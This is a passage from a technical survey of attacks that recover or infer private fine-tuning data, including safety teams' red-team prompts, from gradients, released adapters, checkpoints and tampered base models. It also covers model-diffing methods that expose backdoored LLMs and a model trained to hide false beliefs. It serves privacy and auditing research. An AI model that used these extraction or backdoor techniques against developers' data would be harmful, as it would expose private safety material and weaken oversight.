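*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced gradient inversion. The attacker starts with a random dummy example, computes its gradient, and measures how far that is from the gradient the participant sent. The attacker then adjusts the dummy to reduce the distance, repeating until the two gradients nearly match. The method suits images because a pixel's value can change by a tiny amount at each step.

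Matching works much less well on text because words can't change gradually. *DAGER* (Petrov et al., 2024) measured this with LAMP, a 2022 attack that also uses a language model to favour plausible sentences. On GPT-2, LAMP's ROUGE-1 score, which measures single-word overlap on a scale up to 100, was 73 for a batch of one short sentence and 9 for a batch of eight.

### Testing which words fit the gradient

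DAGER, the attack that Petrov and colleagues propose, tests words one at a time instead of searching for a matching gradient. In the two-word example, both rows of the gradient are weighted sums of the two inputs, so they lie in the same plane as "lighthouse" and "keeper". Every vector (p, q, r) in that plane satisfies −4p + q + 3r = 0. A third word, "garden", has the vector (0, 1, 1), which gives 4 instead of 0, so the attacker can rule it out.

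The rows of a layer's gradient span the same space as its inputs, provided that the batch has fewer tokens than the input vector has entries and that the output errors are linearly independent. The attacker can't separate the positions in a summed gradient algebraically, but doesn't have to, because every way of splitting the sum into separate inputs gives the same span. A wrong word's input vector almost never lies in that span by chance, because real input vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries.

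The attack has two stages:

1. At the first attention layer, each input vector depends only on the token and sometimes its position. The attacker can therefore compute the vector for every token in the vocabulary and keep those that lie in the span, within a small tolerance for rounding.
2. At the second layer, the input also depends on the preceding words. The attacker builds sentences from left to right, adding each surviving token in turn and keeping only the beginnings that pass the same test there.

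For a batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, the first stage narrowed the possible opening tokens from GPT-2's full vocabulary of about 50,000 to fewer than 300. The second-layer test reduced these to the 32 correct ones.

On LLaMA-2 7B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, reconstructions of 128 sentences at once scored 98 or higher. GPT-2's vectors have 768 entries, and its score on film reviews fell from 98 with 32 reviews to 3 with 64, which had too many tokens for vectors of that size. BERT is harder to attack because it reads in both directions, so the attacker has to guess a whole sentence before testing any of it. Its scores for eight sentences ranged from 37 to 74.

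In most of these experiments, the model was trained to predict one label for each sentence, such as whether a review was favourable. The attack recovered the full sentence even though the model was never trained to predict it. Masking the loss on a red-team prompt therefore does not protect the prompt from an attacker who sees the gradient, because the prompt is still an input.

### Attacks on adapters

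A participant who trains a LoRA gives the attacker far less information. Each row of A's gradient is still a weighted sum of input vectors, but A has only r rows, so the span test works only when there are fewer tokens than the rank. Petrov and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B with a batch of four reviews and a rank of 256, scoring about 95. They first had to train the adapter for three passes, because A's gradient is zero while B is zero. At a rank of 16, the test would be limited to about a sentence of text.

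*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attacks an older design, often called a bottleneck adapter. This small network, inserted between the model's layers, compresses each input vector to a shorter one, sets negative values to zero, and expands the result again. The attack, UTR, divides weight gradients by bias gradients, as in the one-word case, and uses the results to define a span. It tests the vocabulary against that span to get an unordered bag of words. It then assembles sentences from these words, discards those with repeated words, bad grammar or implausible meaning, and tests the rest against the gradient of a deeper adapter.

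With batches of up to eight sentences, UTR scored above 99 on BERT, GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5-7B. It still scored 100 on Qwen with 128 sentences, but on GPT-2 Large it failed completely on two of the three datasets with 64. Bottleneck width is a better explanation for this failure than GPT-2's left-to-right attention, which Chen and colleagues suggest may be the cause, because Qwen's attention is also left-to-right. They prove that the attack can recover at most as many tokens as the bottleneck is wide, and Qwen's bottleneck was wider.

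Those bottlenecks were also unusually wide, at half the width of the model. *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Sami, Sen and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 to 64 as the typical range, which would limit UTR to a few sentences. Chen and colleagues' results were also less perfect in a further test than in their main scores. The share of sentences restored fell by 12 to 20 percentage points as the batch size rose from 1 to 32, whatever the bottleneck width.

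Sami and colleagues studied image models and assumed a more powerful attacker, a server that alters both the base model and the bottleneck adapters before sending them out. The model cuts each image into patches. The altered base passes these patches to the adapters almost unchanged, and the adapter neurons are meant to respond to only one patch each. Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient then recovers its patch. An adapter has at most about 64 such neurons, compared with 3,072 in one of the model's ordinary layers, so the attack combines several adapters and can run over several rounds. It recovered large batches of images from three standard datasets with high fidelity.

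*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) extends the same group's idea to LoRA. The malicious server reverses LoRA's usual initialization by setting A to zero and choosing B (the paper swaps the names of the two matrices). It also rewrites the vectors that encode each token's position in the sentence. As a result, a single token dominates each row of A's gradient, which lets the server recover that token. With a rank of 4, the server recovers four tokens per layer, so four layers are enough for a 16-token sentence. With one sentence per batch, recovery was perfect or nearly perfect on most of the models tested.

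With several sentences in the batch, each row gives an average of the words at one position. The server looks for the vocabulary entries most similar to that average, so it still has to work out which words belong to the same sentence. Recovery falls steadily as the batch grows:

| Sentences in the batch | DAGER, GPT-2 | DAGER, LLaMA-2 7B | UTR, GPT-2 Large | UTR, Qwen2.5-7B | MineGrad, rank-4 LoRA |
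|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86–91% |
| 32 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60–66% |
| 64 | 3 | 98 | 0 | 100 | 42–52% |
| 128 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | not tested |

The DAGER and UTR columns are ROUGE-1 scores on film reviews. DAGER uses gradients for the full weight matrices. The MineGrad column is the share of tokens recovered across five datasets of 16-token texts.

### When someone else supplies the base model

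DAGER and UTR are passive attacks, in which the server follows the training procedure and only reads what it receives. The two attacks by Sami's group require the server to change the model first. An outsider who downloads a public adapter can't do that, but whoever made the base model could have done it before the adapter was trained. A safety team that tunes another organisation's model is in a similar position to a participant who accepts a model from the server.

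MineGrad itself would be poorly suited to attacking a released adapter. It isn't designed to keep the model accurate, and a team is unlikely to publish a model that failed to learn. The attacker must also control the starting adapter, which a team normally creates itself.

Feng and Tramèr designed an attack for this case in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024). Their attacker alters a base model once, sees nothing of the training, and reads private examples from the final weights. The main difficulty is that thousands of later training steps would normally blur anything one step had written. They use a "data trap", a neuron that records one example and then switches off.

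The neuron computes h = max(0, w·x + b), and the attacker sets w and b so that very few examples activate it. Suppose that example x̂ does, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h. One step of gradient descent changes w by −ηg x̂ and b by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. For any later example x, the value inside the brackets is now

(w·x + b) − ηg(x̂·x + 1)

The attacker arranges the rest of the network so that g is usually large and positive, and scales the inputs so that x̂·x + 1 is positive too. The value is then negative for every later example, so the neuron outputs zero, receives no more gradient, and keeps what it has stored. After training, the attacker subtracts the original weights from the final ones to get a delta. Dividing the change in w by the change in b then gives x̂, as in the one-word calculation.

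The trap fails if g is negative, which happens when the model classifies the captured example correctly. In a task with C classes, the chance of this is about 1 in C. If two examples in one batch activate the trap, it stores a mixture of them. To capture whole sentences, Feng and Tramèr built groups of traps that respond to successive positions in the same text. They tuned a tampered BERT on a set of short questions and recovered several almost word for word, including "how is easter sunday's date determined?". The traps reduced the tuned model's performance somewhat, but it still reached 78% accuracy.

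This is the strongest evidence that individual training examples can be recovered from a finished model, but it covers only full fine-tuning on classification tasks with plain gradient descent. Feng and Tramèr left LoRA to future work. LoRA freezes the base weights, so a trap built into them could not store anything. An attacker would need a different design that stores the information in A and B.

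Other attacks don't need access to the tuned weights. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes one in which the creator of a base model trains a hidden behaviour into it, then later uses that behaviour to make the tuned model output the queries it was tuned on. Under ideal conditions the method recovered nearly all of them perfectly, and the threat grew with model size. If a safety team did the tuning, those queries could be its red-team prompts. Offering the tuned model only as a service would not stop this attack.

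A separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) uses tampered base models to make membership inference more precise. It recommends that developers publish checksums, short codes that are computed from a file and change if anyone alters it. A checksum would expose a modified copy that a third party uploaded, but not a backdoor that the original developer planted, so a safety team still has to decide whether it trusts that developer.

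### Intermediate checkpoints can leak more than the final model

Training in rounds produces a series of models, and earlier ones may hold text that the last one has partly forgotten. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 simulated participants, 20 of whom trained in each of 700 rounds. Some participants' data contained invented phone numbers, card numbers and addresses. The attacker was another participant, who saw the shared model but not the other participants' gradients.

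The team tracked how strongly the model favoured the planted strings over others in the same format. This preference rose in rounds that included a participant who held the strings, fell between those rounds, and kept falling after the last one. Prompting the models from those rounds also recovered more strings than prompting the final model.

The attacker could improve on this without interfering in training. Rashid and colleagues took a saved model and exaggerated its weight changes in the layers that respond most to unusual text. With Gemma-2B and rank-16 LoRA adapters, this recovered 125 of 200 planted strings. Their best result, 142 of 200 (71%), needed a server that helped and an attacker who tampered with the model during training. On real sensitive text from Enron emails, exaggerating the changes after training improved little on prompting the saved models.

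These figures come from a fairly easy test. The attacker already knew the opening words of each sentence and had three attempts at the rest, and some of the strings appeared up to 50 times in the training data. It would be harder to guess the start of an unpublished red-team prompt.

Anyone can download a public series of checkpoints, compare them and exaggerate their differences in the same way. How much the earlier checkpoints add depends on the order of the training data. Federated models forget because each participant is absent from most rounds. Centralised training normally returns to every example on each pass, so the last checkpoint of a stage may retain as much as any earlier one. The finding applies more directly to a series that spans several stages. The models that Pappu and colleagues studied still kept many, but not all, of their memorised supervised examples after later reinforcement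 learning, so a checkpoint saved between the two stages could expose text that the final model has lost.

The difference between two neighbouring checkpoints in a series also covers fewer steps, and perhaps fewer examples, than the whole delta, so it is more like a participant's update in federated learning.

### From a participant's update to a released adapter

A released adapter is roughly what a server would receive from one participant who had trained on all the data, for the whole run, before reporting back. It differs from the updates in the passive attacks and in MineGrad in several ways:

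| | Federated update | Released adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1 to 128 | Often thousands |
| Training steps | Usually 1, up to 80 in DAGER's tests | Often thousands |
| Starting weights | Known to the server | Base usually public, A's random start usually unknown |
| Optimiser | Plain gradient descent, or one step of Adam | Usually Adam, over the whole run |

Gradient inversion can work almost as well on the sum of many training steps as on the sum of a few. Rashid and colleagues argue that it is much less applicable to FedAvg, because the server sees only the sum of many steps. Petrov and colleagues tested DAGER on such sums, using GPT-2 and 16 film reviews in batches of four. DAGER scored 98 after two passes over the reviews, 95 after ten and 96 after twenty (80 steps). A higher learning rate had a larger effect, lowering the ten-pass score to 84.

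The attack still works because the inputs to the first attention layer come directly from the embedding table, which turns each token into a vector. If the table doesn't change, these inputs are the same at every step, and the sum of all the gradients lies in the same span as each individual gradient. Only the second-layer inputs change as training updates the weights. The argument also doesn't depend on the order of the batches, so an outsider who doesn't know the order is at little disadvantage.

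The amount of data is a much bigger obstacle. All 80 steps in that test reused the same 16 reviews. A safety set of 10,000 prompts with 30 tokens each has 300,000 tokens, while LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 entries. After full fine-tuning on that much varied text, the span may fill the whole space, in which case every word in the vocabulary would pass the test. With a rank-16 adapter, every word would in general fail, because the adapter's 16 rows mix thousands of inputs and no single word's vector lies in their span.

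Full fine-tuning is a partial exception. In Llama models, a token's first-layer vector doesn't depend on its position, so only distinct tokens count towards the limit. A narrow dataset could contain fewer than 4,096 distinct tokens even if it had thousands of examples. In principle, the first-layer delta would then reveal which words the data contained, but not the sentences.

Adam probably spoils this, because after one step its rescaling leaves little more than the signs of the gradient's entries. In the example with "lighthouse" and "keeper", the two rows become multiples of (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1), which span a different plane that contains neither word. Sami and colleagues found that MineGrad still recovered every token of 16-token texts after one Adam step, but they had made each row carry a single token, whose pattern of signs identifies it. They didn't test a second step. Petrov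 and colleagues used plain gradient descent throughout their FedAvg tests.

LoRA adds a further difficulty because the span test requires the change in A, but the file contains A's final value, which includes its unknown random start. An outsider may be able to subtract that start if the developer publishes the training code and random seed. B starts at zero, so its final value is its whole change, but its gradient contains only inputs compressed by A.

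Full fine-tuning could leave a simpler trace that survives a long run, because it often includes the embedding table. If the model doesn't share this table with its output layer, a token's row receives a gradient only when that token appears in the input. If a row has never had a gradient, Adam changes it only through weight decay. An outsider could therefore compare the table with the base model's and list the tokens whose rows had changed in other ways. After a large chat-tuning stage, the list would include most common tokens and reveal little, but a few rare words might stand out after a small safety update. This follows from how training works, but none of these studies tried it on a finished model. Standard LoRA doesn't leave this trace because it freezes the table.

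These attacks therefore give little reason to expect that an outsider could read the training text directly from the weights of an ordinary adapter trained on thousands of examples, unless someone had tampered with the base model. A very small update is much riskier. If a developer corrects one weakness by tuning all the weights on 16 prompts for a few passes, then publishes the model from before and after, the situation is close to the FedAvg test in which DAGER recovered nearly everything. The main remaining protections would be Adam and the rounding of the published weights, neither of which the developer probably chose for privacy.

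## Finding the subject of the training data by comparing a model with its base

An outsider who can't recover the text of a fine-tuning set may still be able to find out what it was about. Each example moves the weights a little. Thousands of other examples blur most of what was peculiar to it, while features the examples share move the weights in a similar way each time. In the library example, the 2,000 questions are about different novels, but they all ask about endings and lead to a refusal.

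Model diffing means comparing a tuned model with its base to learn what the tuning changed. Researchers developed it mainly for auditing, such as checking whether someone has trained a hidden behaviour into a model, but an outsider can use it just as well to find out what a safety team trained against. The comparison can use the models' weights, their activations (the vectors a model computes while it processes text), or the scores they give to possible next tokens. Some researchers also train another model to interpret the weight change.

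### The main directions of the delta

WeightWatch, which Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) introduced in *Watch the Weights*, looks for the subject in the weights. It applies singular value decomposition, which splits the delta of one matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

If the matrix receives an activation a, the tuning changes its output by

ΔWa = σ₁(v₁ᵀa)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀa)u₂ + …

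Each v is a pattern in the input, and vᵀa measures how strongly the input a matches it. The tuned matrix adds the corresponding direction u to its output in proportion to that match, scaled by σ. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 such pieces per matrix, while a fully tuned matrix can have thousands.

The method has four steps:

1. In every layer, calculate the delta of the last matrix in the attention block and the last matrix in the feed-forward block. These two matrices add to the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer.
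2. For each matrix, keep the 20 u vectors with the largest σ, which gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run the tuned model on many ordinary conversations. At each token, compute the cosine similarity between the activation h and each direction, hᵀu / (‖h‖‖u‖).
4. For each direction, read the conversations with the highest and lowest similarities and work out what they have in common.

Zhong and Raghunathan also record the range of these similarities across ordinary conversations for each direction, then flag any conversation that falls outside the range for any direction. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low on a given direction, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n.

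They tested the alarm on three models that other researchers had trained. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter on a model meant to forget the books, and 95.42% of harmful conversations on a model trained to break off harmful answers. On a model meant to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, it flagged only 36.21% of conversations on those topics. It flagged fewer than 2% of ordinary chats.

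In those tests, the researchers already knew the subject. An outsider would have to discover it by reading the extreme conversations. That also worked on the Harry Potter model, where many of the extreme conversations were about the books. But the method can only find subjects that occur in the conversations. Public chat logs contain plenty about Harry Potter, but they may contain nothing about an obscure weakness that a developer has quietly fixed.

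### WeightWatch on released chat models

Zhong and Raghunathan then ran a million conversations through three widely used instruction-tuned models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring conversations in at most ten words, and the researchers counted keywords in these summaries. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so they could also check 3,000 examples from it, using another language model to sort them by subject.

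| Subject | OLMo directions | Qwen directions | Llama directions | Share of OLMo's tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 15 (1.5%) | 23 (2.1%) | 64 (5.3%) | 4.8–7.7% |
| Emoji | 1 (0.1%) | 26 (2.3%) | 2 (0.2%) | 0.07–0.13% |
| Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator | 3 (0.3%) | 5 (0.4%) | 1 (0.1%) | 0.10–0.13% |
| Poetry | 3 (0.3%) | 12 (1.1%) | 33 (2.7%) | 1.0–1.3% |
| Politics | 0 | 6 (0.5%) | 0 | 1.7–3.7% |

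The ranges in the last column cover OLMo's supervised and preference data.

Some of these findings match the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in half its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. WeightWatch therefore correctly picked out Qwen, but its counts did not show that OLMo uses emoji about four times as often as Llama.

When checked against OLMo's data, the method found three directions for Midjourney prompts, which made up about one example in a thousand, but none for politics, which was much more common. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some data may be present without changing a model's behaviour much. OLMo's tuning data contained a lot of mathematics, but the model scored only 8.5% on a school mathematics test, compared with 80.6% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. An outsider therefore can't treat the counts as proportions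 of the training data, or conclude that a subject was absent because the method didn't find it.

The Midjourney result is also less certain than it looks. A share of 0.1% is only about three examples in the sample. All three models had directions for Midjourney, and the researchers used the same conversations for each, so the result may partly reflect an unusual kind of text in those conversations.

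### Turning weight directions into words

An outsider can also read the directions without any conversations. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, convert each u vector directly into a ranked list of tokens. The simplest conversion, called the logit lens, treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it had already reached the output layer. Since the layers in between normally rotate and mix such vectors, the team also tried multiplying u by a matrix J that approximates their average effect:

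token scores = W_U norm(Ju)

Here W_U is the output matrix, which gives each token its score, and norm is the model's final rescaling step. The outsider can estimate J from the base model alone.

The team tested this on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, such as bringing up whales, that a trigger in the prompt switches on. With a refined version of J, the method placed a word for the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, and an outsider would have to recognise it in the lists.

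They also looked for the trigger, using the matrices that read from the residual stream. Because a linear layer's gradient is built from output errors multiplied by training inputs, the v vectors of such a matrix's delta should point towards those inputs. The team ordered every token in the vocabulary by how well its activation matched these vectors. The trigger ranked first or second, except when the hidden behaviour dominated the training data.

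A control model trained on the same prompts, but with normal answers, ranked the trigger just as high. This is a false alarm for an auditor looking for backdoors, but it is useful to someone trying to learn about private prompts, because it means the weights can reveal a distinctive word from the prompts even if the model learned no special response to it. However, a trigger recurs across many training prompts, so the result doesn't show that a word used once could be found.

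### Activation differences on unrelated text

The Activation Difference Lens, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, needs no text about the subject either. The team ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through both models and compared the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens. For each position j, they averaged the difference over all the texts:

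δⱼ = average of (hⱼ,tuned − hⱼ,base)

They then turned δⱼ into words in several ways, including the logit lens and Patchscope. Patchscope uses a prompt in which the model repeats one word after another. The researchers replaced the activation at the end of the prompt with a scaled copy of δⱼ and recorded which token the model predicted. They also steered the tuned model by adding a multiple of δⱼ to its activations as it answered unrelated requests.

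One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its Patchscope list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers asked a model tuned on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer promoted high-growth stocks.

The full test used 33 models fine-tuned from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on bad advice, six had been trained to hide a word in a guessing game, and one was the cat model. An agent built on GPT-5 tried to describe each model's training. It could send a limited number of prompts to the base and tuned models, and in some runs it also received the lens results. A second language model graded its descriptions.

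| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Broad subject identified | Specific details identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results and sample answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results and sample answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Sample answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the lens, the agent was more than twice as good at identifying the broad subject and, by the team's count, over 30 times better at identifying details. The ratio for details is imprecise because the agent almost never succeeded without the lens. When the team used a weaker version of GPT-5 as the agent, the success rates were 60% with the lens and 6% without it.

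The subject shows up on unrelated text probably because the models overfit. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by expecting baking all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the tuned activation that lies along δ with the base model's value:

h′ = P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned, where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

This made predictions on the tuning data worse for all three models tested. On ordinary web text, it improved predictions for two of them, as expected under the overfitting explanation. Predictions from the third, a Gemma model, got slightly worse, but even replacing activations along unrelated directions did noticeable damage to that model.

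The lens also works if the outsider has the wrong starting checkpoint. For ten of the false-fact models, the team compared the final model with the original pretrained one, so the difference also included all the chat training. The agent did about as well as before. A narrow final training stage can therefore remain readable even if the developer never released the checkpoint it started from. Releasing an adapter rather than a fully tuned model makes little difference, since full fine-tuning left only a slightly stronger trace than LoRA.

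Crosscoders, a more elaborate alternative, learn a shared dictionary of directions for both models, including directions that mainly one of them uses. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning and tests them on ten models. The adapted version beat other methods that learn a dictionary, but only matched the simpler methods that don't learn one.

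### Counting the tokens that tuning makes more likely

A model may become slightly more likely to mention baking without ever mentioning it in a normal answer. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) designed *Diff Mining* to detect such small shifts in a model's token scores, called logits. For a token v after a piece of text x, they calculate

Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥ,tuned(x) − ℓᵥ,base(x)

where ℓ is the logit. By default, they do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, or 30,000 contexts in all. In each context, they list the 100 tokens with the largest increases. They then rank every token by how many of these lists include it.

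The team tested the method on a model based on Llama 3.3 70B from an auditing game, in which researchers try to discover what others have trained into a model. This model had learned 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs.

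A single pass over web text found words related to at least a third of the 52 claims. "Chocolate" was in 12.5% of the token lists, and "Kotlin", a programming language that one of the claims was about, was in 14.9%. If the lists were random, any given token would be in fewer than 0.1% of them.

Multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched another claim, about answers in Spanish. Mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matched a claim about how to write probabilities. An outsider with a guess about the subject can therefore choose text that makes that guess easier to confirm.

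However, a list of words doesn't show what the model learned about them. The researchers already knew the 52 claims when they matched "iron", "aluminum" and "atomic" to a supposed preference for quoting atomic numbers. An outsider would learn only that the data was related to chemical elements. The list also included many digits and common words such as "for" and "with", which have no obvious connection to the claims.

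If the training data covered several subjects, an outsider can try to separate them. Kocher and colleagues arrange the largest logit increases in a matrix M, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximate it as the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group appears in each context. For a model tuned on false facts about baking and Python code comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, another contained mostly coding words, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. The groups therefore reveal the style of the data as well as its subject. Similarly, a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 became more likely to use "Hmm", "Maybe"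 and "Okay".

### Amplifying the difference

Instead of listing tokens, an outsider can make the tuned model write while exaggerating everything that distinguishes it from its base. This is logit difference amplification. At each step, the next token is drawn from a distribution p* given by

log p* = (1 + β) log p_tuned − β log p_base + constant

where β sets how much to exaggerate. With β = 1, a token's new probability is proportional to p_tuned²/p_base. Suppose the library assistant begins a sentence, and both the tuned and base models give "book" a probability of 0.30. Tuning has raised "spoiler" from 0.002 to 0.04. The weights for the new distribution are 0.30 for "book" and 0.80 for "spoiler", so the less likely word becomes the more likely one.

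Aranguri and McGrath, of the interpretability company Goodfire, used amplification in 2025 to bring out rare undesirable behaviours in tuned models. Kocher and colleagues note that if the relevant words are still very unlikely after tuning, the β needed to bring them out may turn the text into nonsense. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it measures the differences without generating text from them.

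Amplification can reveal much more than the subject. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) combine it with prompts that omit the chat template and are either empty or a single vague word such as "The" or "In". To keep the text coherent, they also exclude any token that is less than a tenth as likely as the tuned model's most probable token.

The test used the 20 false-fact models from the lens study. For 16 of them, a description based on 50 generated texts averaged at least 4 out of 5, a grade that required at least two exact details, such as names or numbers. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 under the same grading, where a 2 meant that the description identified only the general subject. Amplification helped most with the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, raising its average score from 1.82 to 3.49 at the default β of 1.

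The generated texts also contained details that the creators of the data hadn't intended to teach. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented an expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez and reused her across unrelated subjects. She appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents for four subjects, and in 14% to 48% of the texts generated by the corresponding tuned models. For the baking models, she appeared in 49% of the generated texts but only 0.5% of the documents. So a name that recurs in the generated texts may well come from the training data, but an outsider can't infer how common it was there.

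These models were easier targets than a model trained on red-team data would be, because they learned from whole documents and not just answers. If a safety team masks its prompts during training, amplification should recover the refusals better than the prompts.

### Changes that appear only in context

The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining both depend on the tuning having some effect on unrelated text, but a developer usually wants a safety update to change only the model's answers to certain requests.

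Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each backdoored model with a penalty for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. Words for the hidden behaviour then ranked much lower in the lists produced by the lens and Diff Mining. The best weight-based method was mostly unaffected, because the delta still had to encode the behaviour.

Weight comparisons have their own limitations. WeightWatch examines only the matrices that write to the residual stream, so it can't detect a change confined to the matrices that read from it. Someone can also shuffle a layer's hidden units without changing what the model computes, which makes the two sets of weights look different everywhere. The lens and Diff Mining still worked in both cases. An outsider with both sets of weights can run all these methods, so a developer gains little by defeating only one.

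Comparing a model with its base can also miss a subtle change among the side effects of training. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares a simple method based on a language model with one based on a learned dictionary of activation directions. Both methods detected that a Qwen model had learned to give harmful advice. Neither detected the intended change in a Gemma model, which had learned to assume its user was female, though both found other real differences between that model and its base.

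### Narrow updates and full post-training

Most of these successes come from models tuned on one narrow subject, often with no other data. Minder and colleagues warn that such models are unrealistically easy to read. They tested this by training on 40,000 false-fact documents mixed with up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent no longer averaged above 2 out of 5 for any model.

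Mixing can also interfere with what the developer wants to teach. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, a one-to-ten mixture reduced the traces to the level of unrelated text, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models retained more of the traces and more of the false facts.

Another method may still detect a trace that is too weak for the lens. Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the lens on Qwen models trained to believe the false baking facts, using up to twice as much web text as documents. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every ratio, and its results helped the agent more. However, the test covered only one subject and one small model. It also read the activation differences with the logit lens, which Minder and colleagues had found less effective than Patchscope. Ordinary chat data also did not completely hide the subject in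 models tuned on bad advice. The agent with the lens still did better on these models than an agent that could send 50 prompts but did not have the lens.

Mixing several specialized subjects may offer less protection than adding general text. Brzozowski and colleagues tuned a small Llama model on four public datasets about causes and the order of events. Amplification identified all four datasets, including their question templates.

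Subjects are harder to identify after a full post-training run, which mixes many of them. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three models and found little or no readable trace of the chat data. They didn't have the real data, so they judged relevance using a different public dataset, which may have hidden some matches. WeightWatch's results on OLMo, Qwen and Llama show that a full run can still reveal particular emphases. An outsider might learn that a developer trained heavily on emoji or refusals, but shouldn't expect to get a complete list of subjects, let alone identify a single weakness that a few hundred red-team examples addressed.

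The subject of a safety update trained only on one weakness is relatively easy to identify, since all the examples share it. But none of these studies tested an update that a developer had issued, and a real one could be harder to read. It might use far fewer than 40,000 examples, and Minder and colleagues found that smaller training sets leave weaker traces. The developer might also mix in ordinary conversations to keep the model useful, which would partly hide the subject, even if unintentionally.

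## Models trained to describe a weight change in words

Lenses and Diff Mining produce lists of words, and someone still has to work out what the words have in common. Several teams have instead trained a model to describe a delta in a sentence, such as "I decline to reveal how novels end." An outsider can't use the private model's delta as a training example, because they don't know the right description for it, but they can make as many deltas with known descriptions as they like and train on those.

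### The shared recipe

1. Take a public base model M and write descriptions y₁, …, yₙ of things a model could learn.
2. For each description, generate a small dataset that teaches it, fine-tune M on that dataset, and keep the delta Δᵢ.
3. Add Δᵢ and a trainable reader R (usually a LoRA adapter) to M, ask a general question q such as "What topic were you trained on?", and train R to make the model answer yᵢ.
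4. Replace Δᵢ with the delta of interest and ask again.

The third step minimises

L(R) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(yᵢ,ₜ | q, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ ; M + Δᵢ + R)

Training changes only R. Because q contains no clue about the right answer, R can do better than a general guess only by using what Δᵢ changed in the model. In effect, R enables the tuned model to answer q by describing itself.

A reader works only with deltas from the base model it was trained on. Making the practice models takes a lot of compute, but applying the finished reader to each new adapter takes little. Two of the teams below have published their readers, so an outsider whose target uses the same base model may not need to train one.

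### Hidden topics and headlines

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) named this method Diff Interpretation Tuning in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. For their first test, they made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which taught the model to bring up one topic, such as the NBA, only if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is" and the right three digits. A training penalty kept the model close to the base model otherwise.

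The team trained a reader on 4,660 of these adapters and tested it on the other 100. On Qwen3-4B, the reader's guesses averaged 4.76 out of 5, where 5 meant a nearly identical topic. The tuned model scored 1.21 when asked the same question without the reader. A separate language model that guessed from the tuned model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

The reader therefore identified the topic without the code that triggered it. The activation lens and Diff Mining are much weaker on changes that appear only in certain contexts, as many safety updates do.

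In the second test, each of 8,860 adapters was trained on 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline. The reader model had to produce the headline, which appeared in none of the stories. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B, so it could summarise the training data in a sentence. Such a summary gives the subject in more detail than a word list does, but it doesn't recover the text.

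Neither reader worked on the other's type of adapter. On Qwen3-4B, the topic reader scored 1.25 on the news adapters, and the news reader scored 1.22 on the topic adapters. An outsider would therefore have to know roughly what kind of training to expect. The adapter's rank mattered less, since a reader trained only on rank-1 adapters also worked on higher ranks and, to varying degrees, on fully tuned models.

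### Introspection adapters and AuditBench

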